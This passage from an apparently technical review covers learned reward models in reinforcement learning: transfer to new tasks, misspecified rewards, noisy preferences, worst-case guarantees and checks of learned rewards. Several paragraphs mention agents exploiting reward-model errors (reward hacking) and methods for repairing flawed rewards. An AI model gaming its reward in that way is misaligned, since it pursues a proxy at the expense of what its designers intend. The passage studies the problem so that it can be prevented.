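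These are worst cases, and more recent experiments have found useful transfer. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) trained a reward model on three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a drawer. Without further training, the model supplied rewards for two unseen tasks, including closing a door. Agents trained with these rewards did about as well as, or better than, agents whose reward model had been trained on the target task. The new tasks shared properties with the old ones, so the experiment did not test the model on completely unfamiliar behaviour.

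*Beyond Pixels* (2026) tested reward models after changes to object positions, camera viewpoints or the objects themselves. The baseline models failed badly because the images looked different. A method designed to learn rewards that don't depend on such changes kept high success rates, though the test used only two base tasks.

The reward model in *AgentRM* (2025) learned only from states produced by LLaMA-3-8B, but it also improved agents built on other language models, raising the score of one based on the larger LLaMA-3-70B by 12.6 points. In this test, the reward model scored states that existing agents had produced. Training a new agent to maximize the same reward would be a harder test, because the agent could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

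### Poor models and too little data

In Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's driving task, a better way of forecasting features lost its advantage when the agent had to learn the reward. Learning a reward is a similar bottleneck in preference learning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of pretrained model either with a separate reward network or directly on preferences. The average return on Quadruped was 714 with the reward network and 847 with the direct method, and on Cheetah it was 537 and 622. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the reward network may not account for the whole gap.

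The driving task also showed that more data cannot fix a reward model of the wrong form. The same should be true of inferred rewards, since a model cannot learn the weight of a feature it lacks, however many comparisons it is trained on. In one benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, a pandemic-control agent learns from a reward that leaves out political costs, although the true reward gives them a weight of 10. In another, a traffic agent's reward measures speed, although the true goal is a short commute.

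It is less clear that a wrong model generally does more harm than too little data. McKinney and colleagues' network could represent the simple HalfCheetah reward, and every condition used the same number of comparisons. The conditions differed in the behaviour being compared, and that difference was enough to make new agents fail. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200, performance on Quadruped fell by only about 10 per cent. The behaviour shown in the comparisons can therefore matter more than the number of comparisons.

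### Recovery and gradual decline

Successor-feature agents often recover quickly after a task changes because the new reward they receive at every step corrects them. An agent trained on a frozen reward model does not get this correction, however long it trains.

People can restore some of that correction by judging the new policy's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward function written by a person and learn a correction g to add to it:

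corrected reward = written reward + g

In each round, an agent learns to maximize the corrected reward. The method then collects preferences between this agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and updates the correction g. If the written reward ranks a pair correctly, a penalty keeps g close to zero on both trajectories. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the penalty applies only to the preferred trajectory, so the method tends to lower the reward for the bad behaviour instead of raising it for the good. On a set of tasks where agents exploit flawed rewards, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons always include the behaviour that the current reward encourages, which a fixed dataset may not contain.

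Barreto and colleagues found that performance declined gradually as they added noise to an agent's features. Random errors in preferences can have a similar effect. If a fraction q of answers is flipped, a segment that the person would choose with probability P wins with probability

P(1 − 2q) + q

In the example above, flipping 20 per cent of answers reduces the preferred segment's share from 65 to 59 per cent. The estimate of D falls from 0.6 to about 0.35 but keeps the right sign. When 50 per cent are flipped, the answers contain no information. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Quadruped, with a gradual decline up to 20 per cent noise and a drop for every preference-based method near 50 per cent.

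This pattern holds only if the errors are random. If people consistently overlook a harmful result, more answers will make the agent more confident in the wrong reward. A small error in a rarely visited state can also have no effect until an agent reaches that state, as the near-zero returns in McKinney and colleagues' grid suggest.

### What an explicit weight vector makes possible

Successor features keep the reward weights in a separate vector, w, so people can inspect them, correct a wrong one and see which stored policy the agent will now choose, whereas changing the objective of a policy that contains no separate reward usually requires more training.

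Learned features are sometimes easy to interpret. In CoinGrid, Filos and colleagues found that three of their features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins, though nobody had labelled the colours. But most behaviour foundation models have dozens or hundreds of learned features, and nothing guarantees that each one has a simple meaning. Different weights can also describe the same reward, as the colour-and-shape example showed.

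A linear reward model is also less able than a neural network to assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states. McKinney and colleagues did not test a linear model, but one with suitable features might have avoided some of the failures they found. With unsuitable features, it would consistently extend its errors to new states.

Explicit weights also allow a designer to limit the possible loss. Let ψ̂ be the successor features of the policy that scores highest under the estimate ŵ, and ψ* those of the best stored policy under the true weights w. Then:

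loss = wᵀ(ψ* − ψ̂) ≤ (w − ŵ)ᵀ(ψ* − ψ̂)

This applies the argument behind Tu and colleagues' bound to stored policies. The loss can be large only if the weights are wrong and the two policies collect very different features. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's first theorem allows unlimited losses because it does not limit the difference in features. A successor-feature agent already predicts this difference for its stored policies.

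In the rooms example, policies A and B differ by (1.6, −1.3, −0.1), and A leads by 0.18 under the estimated weights (0.5, 0.4, 1). If every weight is within 0.05 of its true value, the error in this lead is at most 0.05 × (1.6 + 1.3 + 0.1) = 0.15, so A is certainly better. If the weights may be off by 0.1, the error can reach 0.30, and A could be worse than B by up to 0.12. The agent can run this check before it acts, provided its forecasts are accurate and it has a reliable range for the weights.

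When the agent observes rewards and the reward is linear, the confidence ellipsoid of Rupf and colleagues provides such a range. An agent that infers its reward from preferences can compute a similar range, but only if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how people choose.

Without a reliable range, a designer can train the agent for the worst plausible reward. Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward has a correlation r with the available proxy reward on the states that a reference policy visits. Their agent maximizes its return under the worst reward that fits this assumption. After rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed improvement over that policy is

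rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its visits differ from those of the reference policy. If P is 1, the guarantee falls to zero when χ² reaches about 2 with r = 0.7, or about 5.3 with r = 0.9. Increasing the time spent in a single state from 1 to 20 per cent adds 3.6 to χ². A loosely correlated reward can therefore be trusted only if the agent stays close to the reference policy's behaviour. The guarantee does not cover states that the reference policy never visits.

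One version of the method assumes that the reward is linear in known features, as successor features do. The worst-case reward is then a set of weights on those features, from which designers can see which features the policy is most vulnerable to. This version performed best against the worst linear rewards built from its own features, but its performance fell in tests with features of the true reward that it had not seen in training. The version without the linear assumption declined very little.

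Liu and colleagues also had to choose r without knowing the true reward. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a glucose-control task. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Checking a learned reward

The most direct check of a learned reward is to freeze it, train new agents on it from scratch and judge their behaviour. This takes several agents per reward model, because McKinney and colleagues found that retrained agents could do either better or much worse than the sampler, the agent trained alongside the reward model. Wilde and Alonso-Mora's results are a reason to run the test in more than one environment.

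A cheaper check is to obtain true reward labels for states that the new policy visits. Let m̂(s) be the policy's discounted number of visits to state s, r̂ the learned reward and r the true one. The amount by which the agent overestimates its own return is exactly

Σ m̂(s)(r̂(s) − r(s))

If the learned reward is too high by an average of 0.05 per step, weighted by the agent's discounted visits to each state, and γ is 0.95, the agent overestimates its return by 1. Estimating that average error from 100 independent reward labels, when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, gives a standard error of 0.03 per step, or 0.6 in the return. Measuring the error only on the original training states could miss the overestimate completely.

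This check finds rewards that are too high where the agent goes, but not good options that the agent avoids. The bound of Tu and colleagues also depends on errors in the states that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but a successor-feature agent has other stored policies, and labelling some of the states they visit would reveal at least some of the good options it misses.

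With a linear model, the agent can also look for gaps in its data without new labels by computing the ridge regression prediction variance, φᵀV⁻¹φ. Preference-based methods can do the same with the feature differences between segments. However, low variance does not rule out that the model is misspecified.

Any check based on people's judgements depends on what those judgements measure. Yang and colleagues used two sets of 100 human comparisons for a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. The answers contradicted the task's reward function 60 per cent of the time in one set and 55 per cent in the other, while random answers would have contradicted it about half the time. Their agents still scored 70 and 89, close to or above the best competing method. The training data came from human demonstrations or from a policy that imitated them, so the agents may have learned most of their skill from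 the data rather than from the preferences. Retraining the agents with shuffled answers would show how much the preferences contributed.
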